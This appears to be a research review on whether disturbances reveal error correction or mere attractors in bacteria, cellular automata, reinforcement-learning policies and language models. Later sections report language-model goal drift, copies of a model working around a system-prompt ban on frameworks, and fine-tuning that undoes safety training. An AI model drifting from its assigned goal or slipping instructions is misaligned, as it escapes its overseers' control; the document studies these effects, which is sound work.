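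The bacteria swam in a channel where the concentration of an attractant rose steadily towards one end. Lee and McShea recorded their positions every half-second and counted only movement along the channel. Persistence was about 0.04 over most of the channel, so only 52% of moves went towards the attractant. Plasticity was 0.714 for one finishing line and 0.502 for another nearer the high-concentration end. These figures include only the bacteria that reached the line while the camera was following them.

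In the second experiment, a person searched for a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger along a 17-by-9 grid of points. Over 40 runs, persistence varied between 0.08 and 0.47 at distances of up to about 12 grid units. It was higher within about 4 units of the source, where the person could feel the warmth. Plasticity was only 0.176, because each extra unit of starting distance added almost six steps to a typical path. Lee and McShea warn against comparing the person with the bacteria because the two tasks were so different.

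They also stress that the scores can't determine whether a system is goal-directed, and offer them only for systems that people already regard as goal-directed. The 1 kg mass on the spring and damper shows why this restriction is necessary. After someone pulls it aside and lets go, it moves straight back without overshooting, so it scores 1 for both persistence and plasticity. The motor that imitates the spring gets the same scores, and both score higher than the bacteria and the person.

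### Creatures without a separate controller

Lenia is a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells all update by the same rule. Each cell can have any value between 0 and 1. At every step, the program computes a weighted average of the values around each cell, and a fixed function of that average raises or lowers the cell's own value. Researchers call Lenia's moving patterns creatures. The program doesn't store a creature's proper shape or compare the actual shape with it.

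Cool and colleagues hid regions of the grid from four such creatures. Cells left the hidden regions out of their averages and gave more weight to what remained visible. Each creature ran for 2,000 steps from the centre of each of ten environments, once for each of 360 starting directions. The most successful creature, the Orbium, moved in a straight line until a hidden region entered the area its cells averaged over, and then turned away, often before its body reached the region. Another often followed the edges of hidden regions, a third sometimes collapsed into a different shape and emerged in the opposite direction, and the fourth usually died on contact with a hidden region.

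To explain the turning, Cool and colleagues tested a permanent blind spot, three cells by three, at every point of each creature's body. The creatures generally turned away from a blind spot on either flank. The spots that caused the sharpest turns lay next to spots that killed the creature or destroyed its shape, and sharp turns occurred only when the creature became badly distorted and took a long time to recover. In the creature that usually died, blind spots were lethal along most of its front, so it seldom had a chance to turn.

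Cool and colleagues interpret these results using basins of attraction. The attractor is the creature's shape, and because the rules are the same in all directions, a creature can have that shape whichever way it faces. A disturbance that nearly pushes the shape out of its basin can leave the creature facing a new direction once the shape recovers. It is less clear why creatures usually turn away from the danger. Cool and colleagues say that they might not have done so, and that nobody can yet predict from the rules alone which creatures will.

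The Orbium would do well on an obstacle test, because it steers round a danger it has not met before and begins to turn at a distance. The result would be a false positive, since no part of the Orbium detects an error in its shape or heading and acts to reduce it. It keeps its new heading after a turn, so Powers's test would suggest that it controls its shape but not its direction. Among these cases, the Orbium is the clearest evidence that flexible avoidance can come from the dynamics of an attractor alone. The evidence covers only four creatures and one kind of disturbance, but one such creature is enough to show that this is possible.

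### Combining interventions

Suppose a room stays near 20 °C, and an experimenter does not know whether it contains a thermostat, the tank of wax, or a constant-power heater with a safety cut-out. If the room stays warm in colder weather, the experimenter can rule out the heater but not the wax. If the room goes cold when a lamp shines on the suspected sensor, the experimenter can rule out the wax, because the lamp would only melt a little of it, but not the heater, because the lamp would trip its cut-out. Only the thermostat would produce both results.

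This combination works because the experimenter has correctly guessed both what the system regulates and which part senses it. If the lamp shines on the wrong part of the thermostat, the room stays warm and the thermostat gives the same result as the wax. Biologists could avoid this mistake with *E. coli* because they knew which proteins to change. In Lenia, the experimenter can't interfere with sensing alone, because the same cells make up the creature's body and gather its information. Hiding part of the grid therefore also changes how the body develops. Passing both tests also doesn't establish agency in Kenton and colleagues' sense. The thermostat passes both, but it would leave its heater on even if the heater began to cool the room.

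## What do disturbances reveal about agents trained by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a program that chooses actions in a game or simulated world, by trial and error. The policy is usually a neural network, and it receives numerical rewards for how well it does. The training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The network usually stops changing when training ends. A high score shows that the finished policy works under its training conditions, but not that it corrects errors, because a memorized list of moves can earn the same score if conditions never vary.

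### Acting without looking

The Atari 2600 console had no source of randomness, so in the original Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of its games that researchers use to test learning programs, the same moves led to the same result almost every time. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called the Brute that exploits this. It records the sequences of moves and screens it has been through, repeats the best one so far, and occasionally tries a random move. In an earlier comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. In Asterix, it scored 6,909, about twice as much as DQN, a reinforcement-learning program that chooses its moves from the last few screens.

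Machado and colleagues then introduced "sticky actions", which give the game a 25% chance at every time step of repeating the previous move instead of carrying out the new one. The game now carries out a sequence with 20 changes of move on time in only 0.3% of attempts. The Brute's score fell to 308 in Asterix and by between 62% and 100% in the other four test games. DQN's scores changed by at most 11%. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for such experiments, uses sticky actions by default.

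The Brute is in effect the kind of lookup table that complicates the agent-like structure problem. Random delays produce histories that it has never recorded, so it has nothing to repeat. DQN's moves must depend on the screen, but a fixed reaction to the latest screens would be enough to explain its scores. Machado and colleagues also trained both programs from scratch with sticky actions, so the comparison is more about learning methods than finished policies.

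Varying only the start of the game is a weaker test. Some researchers let each game run for a random number of steps before the program takes over. Machado and colleagues point out that programs like the Brute still do well, since everything after the start is as predictable as before. A program can memorize one sequence of actions for each starting state.

In a simulated body, the mechanics may also do some of the correcting. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, moved the joints of simulated robots according to

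$$q_i(t)=a_i\sin(\theta_i(t)+\varphi_i)+b_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the desired angle of joint $i$ and $\theta_i$ is a phase that advances like a clock. An optimizer chose about a dozen numbers, such as the size $a_i$ of each swing. The formula contains nothing about where the robot is or whether it is upright. On four robots with legs, these oscillators still scored between 23% and 47% as much as SAC, a strong reinforcement-learning algorithm whose policies receive the full set of sensor readings. On a swimming robot they beat it, by 356 to 240.

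The robots had some feedback, because a standard controller at each joint turned the desired angle into a torque. Raffin and colleagues count this controller as part of the environment. Its torque grows with the distance from the desired angle and falls with the joint's speed, so each joint behaves like a damped spring whose rest position moves. But no part of the system measured the robot's balance or direction. The mechanics of the robots' bodies, joints and the ground kept them going, so a respectable walking score is weak evidence that a policy corrects errors in balance or direction.

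Raffin and colleagues exposed the difference by applying about fifty pushes of 5 N in random directions during each run, which lowered the oscillators' scores. A broken sensor had no effect on the oscillators, but it sharply lowered the performance of a policy trained with SAC. Another SAC policy, trained with noise on the same sensor, learned to ignore it and still did well, so the first policy had come to depend on an input it did not need. Blocking a sensor can thus make a learned policy fail even if the sensor plays no useful part in correcting errors.

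Feedback did not guarantee robustness either. SAC's speed fell from 0.81 metres per second in simulation to 0.04 on a real four-legged robot the size of a cat, because its policy issued rapid, jerky commands. The oscillators slowed only from 0.55 to 0.36 metres per second.

### Pushes that do not stop

A constant push is a more demanding test. Commonly used networks compute continuous functions, so the proof about memoryless force laws applies to any that receive only the present position and velocity. Such a network can't exactly cancel both of two different constant pushes, however long it trains.

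Steady offsets are common in learned drone controllers. In *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026), a learned policy held a drone an average of 10 cm from its target in wind. A conventional controller that repeatedly plans ahead with a model of the drone averaged 4 cm, although the learned policy kept the drone steadier.

An offset can also arise simply because the network has learned the right response only approximately. Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, studied two simulated tasks: holding the voltage of a small power grid constant while the load changed, and making the current in an electric motor follow a reference. For each task they trained 550 standard agents and 550 with an added integrator. The integrator keeps a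 running total that becomes part of the action, and the network controls how fast the total changes.

Each score is the average square root of the error, as a fraction of the permitted range, after the system had settled. In the grid, the best standard agent scored 0.0528 and the best agent with an integrator scored 0.0273, which is 48% lower. In the motor, the integrator reduced the score by 62%, from 0.1236 to 0.0473. The abstract gives the largest reduction as 52%, but that is the share of the error that remained in the grid. A conventional controller with integral action scored 0.0276 in the grid and only 0.0002 in the motor.

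The motor had no hidden disturbance, so a policy without memory could in principle have reached the reference exactly. The standard agent's offset on the motor must therefore come mostly from imprecise learning. An experimenter can distinguish imprecise learning from missing memory by varying the push. An offset caused by missing memory changes with the push, while one caused by imprecise learning is present even without a push.

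Imprecision also explains why an integrator did not remove the motor's error completely. A conventional integrator's total stops changing only when the error is zero, but in Weber and colleagues' design the total stops changing when the network's output is zero. If the network has learned to output zero at a slightly wrong current, the motor settles at that current.

Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, gave their policy a running total of the error. A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. In this one the plasma is vertically unstable, so any displacement grows exponentially unless a coil pushes the plasma back. The basic policy received only the plasma's displacement and set the coil's voltage. Xing and colleagues trained it on a simulation of one discharge and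 tested it on a simulation of another, with a target position that rose by 5 cm and came back within a quarter of a second. The policy's total error, with later errors weighted more heavily, was 14.14, compared with 6.67 for the tokamak's conventional controller. Adding the running total reduced the policy's figure to 3.06.

In more than ten real discharges, Xing and colleagues' policy kept the plasma stable, typically with an average error of 1 to 5 mm. Memorized voltages could not have done this, because the plasma does not tend to return to its position on its own after being displaced. The result is therefore better evidence of feedback than a walking robot's score, though the policy may have needed only to respond to the plasma's present displacement.

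Engineers can also use a disturbance observer as the memory, as in the policy in *End-to-end QP-based policies* (2026). The observer estimates the force of the wind, which it models as constant. When the drone's position differs from the predicted one, the estimate changes in proportion to the difference, so the observer adds up its prediction errors much as integral action adds up control errors. The engineers designed this internal model, and training adjusted the strength of its correction. A small drone in a strong wind then settled with no remaining position error.

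### Can a network learn integral action by itself?

A recurrent network carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next, and could in principle use one of them as a running total. *DOB-Net* (2019) uses a structural similarity between disturbance observers and the GRU, a common recurrent design. The similarity shows that a GRU can store an estimate of the disturbance, but not that training will produce one.

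*PID-Inspired Inductive Biases for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Control Tasks* (Char and Schneider, 2023) uses almost the same system as the 1 kg mass on a spring and damper. The policy applies a force to hold the mass at a chosen position. A policy can learn the force each position requires if the spring never changes, but if the spring's stiffness varies from run to run, that force varies too, and the policy needs memory to find it.

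When the mass, spring and damper varied slightly, the GRU scored best of five methods. With two connected masses, it did worse than a pair of simple PID controllers in every condition, and a policy that received the summed errors directly beat both every time. Char and Schneider find it unclear how a GRU would compute this sum. Their scores combine errors during the movement with those after it, so they don't show whether the successful GRU had learned integral action or used its memory in some other way.

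A network might also learn a running total of the error that slowly fades. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the Low-Level Control of a Quadrotor UAV* (2023) describes steady errors as a frequent problem and adds such a "leaky" integral to the policy's inputs. In the 1 kg example, the total would follow $z'=x-0.01z$ instead of $z'=x$. It would stop changing at $z=100x$, so a steady 2 N push would leave the mass 1.9 cm from the target. A spring 26 times as stiff as the original would leave the same offset. This memory greatly reduces the error, but an experimenter would have to look at how the mass reaches its final position to distinguish it from a stiff spring.

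*Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) gives the clearest report of learned integral action. A drone's controller learned in simulation to use it against disturbances, but a steady error remained in real flight. The researchers tried a pure integrator, slower forgetting, different rewards and training with disturbances. Some of these helped, but none removed the error. Estimating the error and adding it to the reference worked. The running total of a steady error keeps growing, so integral action should eventually overcome the error if the network keeps responding to the total. The result therefore suggests that the network's response was limited or suited only the simulated aircraft. A test in the simulator alone would have overestimated how well the controller corrects errors.

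Quadrotors, drones with four rotors, provide more encouraging evidence. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained 1,000 separate policies, each on a different simulated quadrotor, and then trained one small recurrent network to imitate them all. This network flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms without further training. Two drones in the same position and at the same speed may need very different motor commands, so the network has to infer from the recent past how the drone responds. Eschmann and colleagues call this implicit system identification, because they did not train the network to report a drone's properties. Hovering alone would not require it, since a controller with integral action could raise the thrust until the drone stops sinking. But the network also has to tilt the drone and stop it again, and for that a response adapted to the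 particular drone is more useful than a slowly growing correction.

### Erasing a robot hand's memory

A policy may withstand changed conditions because varied training taught it one way of acting that works in all of them, which amounts to a wide basin of attraction. It may instead react to the present state without memory, or it may store an estimate of how the world behaves and revise it. Interfering with the policy's memory can help distinguish these explanations.

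OpenAI disturbed a trained robot hand in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). The policy, a recurrent network, learned in simulation to flip a Rubik's Cube and turn its faces, while the training program gradually widened the range of cube sizes, weights and other physical properties. The real hand could still manipulate the cube while wearing a rubber glove, with some fingers tied together, or while someone poked it with a toy giraffe, though OpenAI did not measure how well.

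OpenAI ran the measured experiments in simulation. In each of 10,000 trials, the hand had to flip the cube 50 times. Without interference, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds, and the average time per flip fell to about 4 seconds as the trial went on. Training had already ended, so this improvement could only have come from changes in the hidden state. OpenAI then interfered in one of three ways after the 10th and 30th flips.

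- **Erasing the memory.** The time per flip rose sharply, though not to the level of the first flip, and then fell again. The hand almost never dropped the cube.
- **Changing the physics.** The time also rose and fell, but failures were more common than after erasing the memory.
- **Disabling a joint.** Failures jumped and then gradually became rarer. The hand never quite did as well as one whose joint had been disabled from the start.

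The average times include only trials that reached 50 flips, so difficult cubes can't drop out partway and make the policy appear to improve. They don't measure how quickly the hand adapted in the trials it failed.

The policy flipped the cube more slowly after OpenAI erased its memory, even though the cube and the hand were unchanged. A policy that reacts only to the present state would not have slowed down. Reacting only to the present state may still explain the hand's grip, because the hand rarely dropped the cube after the erasure. OpenAI attributes the rarity of drops to the cube already being in a good position by then.

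A wide basin of attraction is harder to rule out. The memory might hold the stage of the current movement as well as facts about the cube, and erasing it would then interrupt a rhythm that the hand soon resumes. The changed physics provides some evidence against this, because outdated memory seems to have been worse than none, just as the motor with integral action keeps pushing after the force it was balancing has gone. But the physics could also have changed while the hand was in an awkward position, causing failures whatever the memory contained. Changing the physics and erasing the memory at the same moment would have helped distinguish these explanations, because if the memory holds an estimate of the physics, erasing it when it is outdated should make failures rarer.

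OpenAI also trained small networks to predict the cube's properties from the policy's hidden state. At the start of a trial, their predictions of whether the cube was larger or smaller than average were no better than chance, but within a few seconds they were right more than 80% of the time. For the cube's mass, accuracy reached only 50–60%. OpenAI suggests that the hidden state keeps what matters for the task, and size matters more than mass for turning a face. These results are consistent with the policy storing an estimate of the cube's size and revising it. They do not prove that the policy uses the estimate, since the hidden state can contain information that doesn't affect any action.

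### When memory returns to a cycle

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent policies on mazes and video games, using several network designs and two very different training methods. Each policy attempted the same task repeatedly and kept its memory between attempts. Once it had mastered the task, its hidden state followed the same closed loop on every attempt. When Li and colleagues disturbed either the hidden state or the physical state, the hidden state left the loop briefly and then returned. Small deviations shrank in trained policies but grew in random networks.

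Li and colleagues describe the loop as an attractor of the policy and the environment together. They suggest that it arises because each new attempt starts the same way, and this regular input pulls the network into a rhythm as it gradually forgets its earlier states. On this account, the memory recovers much as a passive attractor does, without any part comparing its contents with what they should be. But the return to the loop doesn't itself show whether the system is a passive attractor or corrects errors, because a memory that correctly tracked the world would also return to the right contents after someone corrupted it, and a thermostat and its room also form a cycle with a wide basin of attraction.

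Cutting off the sensors would be more informative, because it would reveal which states the network settles into without sensory input. *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (2023) combines this method with targeted changes to the hidden state of a simulated robot as it walks, to study how the robot resists disturbances.

OpenAI was looking for signs of learning, and Li and colleagues for stable cycles, so none of these experiments tested whether the explanation was a wide basin, a memoryless reaction or a revised estimate. One could test this by swapping the memories of two robot hands that are at the same stage of a flip but hold cubes of different sizes. If the policy relies on a memoryless reaction, the swap will change nothing. If the memory holds only the rhythm of the movement, the swap will hardly matter, because both hands are at the same stage.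 If it holds an estimate of size that the policy uses, the hand with the small cube should at first move as if the cube were large, and then adjust. This applies Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling procedure to a policy's memory.

### Editing a plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one wrong push may make a level unsolvable. No basin of attraction leads to the solution from such a position, so a good player has to look ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a recurrent network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in planning procedure. The researchers could predict from its hidden state which way it would later move across particular squares and push the boxes. When they altered the hidden state to represent a different route, the network's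 moves changed accordingly.

The edit goes further than reading the size of a cube from the robot hand's memory, because it shows that the stored information affects what the network does. A memoryless reaction to the screen could not explain this effect. But the effect alone does not establish planning, since overwriting the running total in the motor's computer also changes the motor's force. The two cases differ because the network's hidden state represents moves it has not yet made, while the running total records one present force.

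A plan also doesn't have to involve error correction. The network could form a complete route at the start and follow it to the end, and in a game without surprises it would do just as well. An experimenter could test for error correction by moving a box after the route has formed and checking whether the route in the hidden state changes before the network's next move. Even a network that planned a new route might lack a model that it can revise. Richens and colleagues' method might recover the rules of Sokoban from a capable player's choices, but training may have fixed those rules permanently in the network. If the experimenter swapped the effects of "left" and "right", such a network could keep choosing the correct route but move in the wrong direction when it tried to follow it.

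## Do language models correct themselves or settle into attractors?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it turns the text so far into long lists of numbers called activations and passes them through a series of layers, each of which adds to them. The model then appends the new token to the text and repeats the process. The weights, which determine what each layer does, stay fixed unless someone trains the model further.

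An experimenter can perturb a model's activations, its text or its weights. The model may return to its earlier behavior in all three cases, but for different reasons.

### Removing part of the network

An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. When researchers remove a head, the output often changes less than the head's contribution would suggest, because later parts of the network partly compensate. Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath and colleagues studied it in 2023 by removing whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text.

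A language model gives every possible next token a score. Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2. The rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. In some cases, removing a head raised the correct token's score.

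Some of this self-repair comes from normalisation, a step that rescales the activations to a standard size before the model computes its scores. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller overall, so the step divides them by a smaller number, which enlarges the contributions that remain. If the correct token's score was 10 and the head supplied 0.5 of it, 9.5 remains. Dividing by a number 2% smaller raises this to about 9.7, which makes up for nearly two-fifths of the loss. The calculation doesn't compare the score with its earlier value or a target. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's contribution on average. Elsewhere they give 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity, and they warn against treating the figure as precise.

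Another part comes from neurons that cancel some of what a head has written. If a head adds 0.5 and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.35, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.15. Such a neuron receives information from the head, but if it always subtracts a share of the head's output, it does so whether the head is right or wrong.

Rushing and Nanda discuss a hypothesis closer to error correction, in which each layer reduces the error in the next-token guess carried by the activations it receives. In support, they found that some heads wrote less when the experimenters added the head's own output to its input, but other heads wrote more. Some basic heads also seem to have no backup. The evidence suggests that part of self-repair is a side effect of the network's arithmetic, and it leaves the rest open. A useful further test would hold the normalisation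 fixed and add equally large contributions towards right and wrong tokens, since only a mechanism that corrects errors should oppose the wrong ones more.

### Damaging the prompt

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, changed the prompt instead of the network. They trained small models on undamaged number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then tested them on sequences with some of the numbers replaced. With 40% of the numbers replaced, the larger of these models still gave the right next number about half the time. Five language models, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B, also answered some questions correctly after Garg and Beck deleted, replaced or misspelled words.

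Garg and Beck tested whether the activations returned to normal by comparing them with those from the undamaged prompt. Their measure of similarity equals 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction. In the larger number-sequence model, the similarity stayed near 0.95 through the layers when the answer was right, and fell to about 0.40 by the last layer when it was wrong. So in the successful cases, the activations where the model made its prediction had barely changed from normal. This looks more like a wide basin of attraction than the repair of an error, and an arithmetic sequence is so redundant that a few intact numbers are enough to continue it. Further training on sequences with half the numbers damaged widened the basin, so that the model kept the same accuracy at 90% damage.

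In the five language models, a simple classifier could detect from the earliest layers whether a prompt was damaged, with almost no mistakes. The models still failed on many of the damaged prompts, so having this information did not ensure recovery. Erasing it from the activations would show whether it contributes to recovery.

### Steering an answer off its subject

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) applied a lasting disturbance. They used sparse autoencoders to break a model's activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They asked the model one of 38 practical questions and strengthened an unrelated feature at every token of its answer. For example, they asked how to organise a closet while strengthening a feature for culinary terms.

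Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and started again. In one answer about calculating probabilities, it began by describing standing, sitting and lying positions, then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability. Another language model graded the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt contained a stray reference to optics, so the steering still had some effect.

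Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 answers, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of all answers. A smaller Llama model and three Gemma 2 models each recovered successfully in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. These figures exclude answers that drifted back to the subject without an explicit restart.

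McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 features whose activity differed between answers paired with their own questions and answers paired with other questions. Setting these features to zero in Llama-3.3-70B reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing comparable features chosen at random did not reduce recoveries. The 26 features therefore contribute to restarts, but most restarts happen without them. About half of the features are more active when the answer is on topic, so they are not all detectors of irrelevance.

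Another experiment suggests where the error signal comes from. McKenzie and colleagues copied the opening of a steered answer into a fresh run without steering and let the model continue. It restarted in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, depending on how much they copied, compared with 2 to 3% under steering. About 95% of the restarts led to a better answer, compared with about half under steering. The model therefore does not need to detect the interference with its activations, because reading its own irrelevant text is enough. (All the copied openings came from answers in which the steered model had recovered, so the rate may be lower for other openings.)

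The text also helps the model stay on topic afterwards. McKenzie and colleagues found that a steered answer started from nothing scored 8.7 for relevance. Starting it with relevant text written without steering raised the continuation's score to 30.4. Text that followed a natural restart scored 54.5. The researchers can't yet say whether the extra improvement comes from the wording of the correction or from something in the activations.

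This is the best evidence for error correction among the cases here. The question supplies a reference, the written answer reveals the error, and the model acts to reduce it while the disturbance continues. But the model usually doesn't restart its answer. Adding an instruction to get back on track raised restarts to 31.7% of answers, while the share of restarts that succeeded stayed about the same. Training a smaller model on examples of self-correction had a similar effect, so a model can learn to write "wait" more often without getting better at correcting itself. A test that blocks the sensor is still missing. It would continue the steering while hiding the irrelevant text from the rest of the network. If restarts continued, the model would have to be detecting the error from something other than that text.

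### Paraphrases that repeat

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. Each version came to resemble the one two rounds earlier, so the text alternated between two groups of similar sentences rather than drifting further and further from the original.

To measure this, they counted the edits needed to turn each text into the text from two rounds earlier and scaled the count to between 0 and 1. Their score, $\tau$, is 1 minus the average scaled count, so a perfect two-round cycle gives $\tau=1$. In English, Llama3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o-mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86.

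The cycle persisted when Wang and colleagues switched between four prompts at random, alternated between four models, or made the choice of words more random. It also persisted when they changed 5% of the text after every round, although $\tau$ fell from 0.77 to 0.73 with synonyms, to 0.66 with random insertions and deletions, and to 0.62 with swapped words. The edits themselves may account for some of that fall, because they make successive texts differ.

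A passive attractor is the natural explanation. In the basic experiment the model receives only the latest version, so it can't compare its output with the text from two rounds earlier, and nothing in the loop stores the cycle as a reference. Wang and colleagues found that the model grew more confident of each paraphrase over the rounds, and that predicting the previous text from the next became almost as easy as predicting the next from the previous. If each text is a likely paraphrase of the other, the model will alternate between them without any monitoring. When the model also saw the previous version and had to avoid it, the cycle lengthened to three rounds.

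Wang and colleagues disturbed the text in every round. A single large edit, followed by undisturbed rounds, would show whether the text returns to the same pair of wordings or settles into a new one.

### Conversations between copies of a model

Anthropic reported a more striking end state in its system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), a document about the model's behaviour in tests. When Anthropic connected two copies of the model and let them talk about anything, they turned to consciousness and their own existence in 90 to 100% of conversations. They then thanked each other, and by 30 turns most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said that it had not trained the model to behave this way.

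Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* proposes that the model has a slight bias towards such subjects, which grows because each copy builds on what the other has written. A bias that grew by a fifth each turn would be more than 200 times as strong after 30 turns. This would explain why the conversation leaves ordinary subjects, but not why it settles where it does.

When the copies could end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but the spiritual exchanges had not begun. This is further evidence against a pursued goal, since copies steering towards bliss would probably have carried on. It also suggests that some of the silence and emoji came from the experiment's design, because two models that have said goodbye but can't leave have little else to write.

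Other models end up in different states. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes 30-turn conversations from early 2026 in which copies of GPT-5.2 drafted increasingly detailed rules and procedures, while copies of Grok drifted into mystical wordplay. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of later tests by Anthropic, reports that the most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and performativity for Claude Opus 4.6 (about 46%). The state therefore changes as developers train new models.

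Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, measured such differences in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content and style. When a model debated a copy of itself, its last replies on different topics were closer to each other than to the last replies of any other model. The replies ended in similar regions when both copies had neutral roles or when the debates were repeated. When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's region, but by different amounts. Claude Haiku moved its partners more than they moved it, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily moved, like a soft spring under a constant push.

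In another test from the Alignment Forum post, the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation) forbade GPT-5.2 to design frameworks or decision trees. The conversation began normally, but by turn 22 one copy was offering the other a branching set of choices, and the last turn was a list of rules for writing a paragraph. This could look like working around an obstacle to reach a goal, but a habit of style also explains it, because when the prompt also set climbing as the topic, the copies stayed on climbing but analysed it in the same technical way.

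In another conversation, Claude Sonnet wrote that it and Grok were repeating themselves and suggested stopping. Grok agreed, but the two then sent each other the same few symbols over and over. Describing the loop accurately did not get them out of it, although they had no way to end the conversation.

These findings favour passive attractors, but nobody in these studies pushed a conversation out of its end state and then let it continue. An experimenter could replace one late message with a question about tax returns and see whether the mystical exchange resumes. Repeating the test with the earlier messages hidden from the model would show whether the accumulated text or the model's own bias brings the exchange back.

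### Errors inserted into reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an experimenter can insert a mistake and see how the model responds. An unchanged answer is weak evidence of correction, because the model might have repaired the mistake or might have ignored the reasoning and answered as it would have anyway. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), corrupting a model's ordinary step-by-step reasoning changed only 9.6% of its final answers. When the model had to split each question into smaller ones, the same treatment changed 28.7% or 33.6% of answers, depending on the method. This suggests that the model had often made little use of its ordinary reasoning.

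Later experiments give the model more opportunity to recover. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) starts the model's reasoning with an unhelpful thought, lets the model continue, and compares its accuracy with that of undisturbed runs. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning, then checks both the rest of the reasoning and the final answer. Checking both shows whether a correct answer followed a correction in the reasoning or came about some other way.

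How easily a model recovers from different kinds of mistake could also reveal the mechanism. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) predicts that models should recover most easily from a wrongly copied number, because the right one appears earlier in the text. They should recover less easily from a miscalculated number, and least easily from a miscalculated number that appears twice. A model that compares each number with the evidence for it would show this order, but so would a model that merely favours the numbers it has seen most often.

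Changing the reference, here the problem statement, would distinguish between these explanations. In one version, the problem gives Anna 12 apples and the experimenter inserts "Anna has 2 apples" into the model's reasoning. In a second version, the inserted sentence is the same but the problem gives her 2. If the experimenter also adds an unrelated 2 to the first version and an unrelated 12 to the second, both versions contain one 12 and two 2s. A model that checks its reasoning against the problem should object to the inserted sentence only in the first version. Until someone runs this test, explicit restarts after irrelevant text remain better evidence of error correction than unchanged answers.

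### Goals that drift

An agent built from a language model usually gets its goal as text at the start of a task. Over a long task it adds thousands more words to its context, and its behaviour may drift from the goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) developed tests for this drift in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) builds on their work to study how pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals.

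Drift can have two causes. A room may cool from 20 °C to 17 °C because the heater is too weak or because someone has turned the dial down. Likewise, an agent may keep its original goal as the reference but fail to correct departures from it, or later text may have replaced the reference. The second is a particular danger for language models because the goal and the disturbances both reach the model as text.

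In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 drifted into the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions where it had a specific task or role. In one, it began by planning a criminal network and ended with fragments of Zen verse. Free conversations also ended in this state, so a passive pull is a more likely explanation for the drift than a newly adopted goal. The other 87% of interactions are not evidence that the model was holding on to its task, because it might have drifted with more turns.

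To find out which cause explains an agent's drift, an experimenter could push the agent away from its new behaviour. If it returns to that behaviour after different kinds of pushes, its reference has probably moved. If it goes wherever the latest text leads, there is little sign that it is correcting towards any goal.

### Retraining the weights

Developers first pre-train a language model on a very large body of text, then train it on a much smaller set of examples to make it helpful and safe. A little further training can undo the second step. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment* and compare the model to a spring.

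In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved a model at three points during training on examples of good answers. They then trained later versions on answers from earlier ones (going back) and earlier versions on answers from later ones (going forward). Going back gave a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny. For one version of Llama 2, the error was 0.159 going back and 0.202 going forward. They interpret this as resistance to leaving the pre-trained state. Another possible explanation is that a later version can predict an earlier version's answers more easily because it has already passed through that earlier stage.

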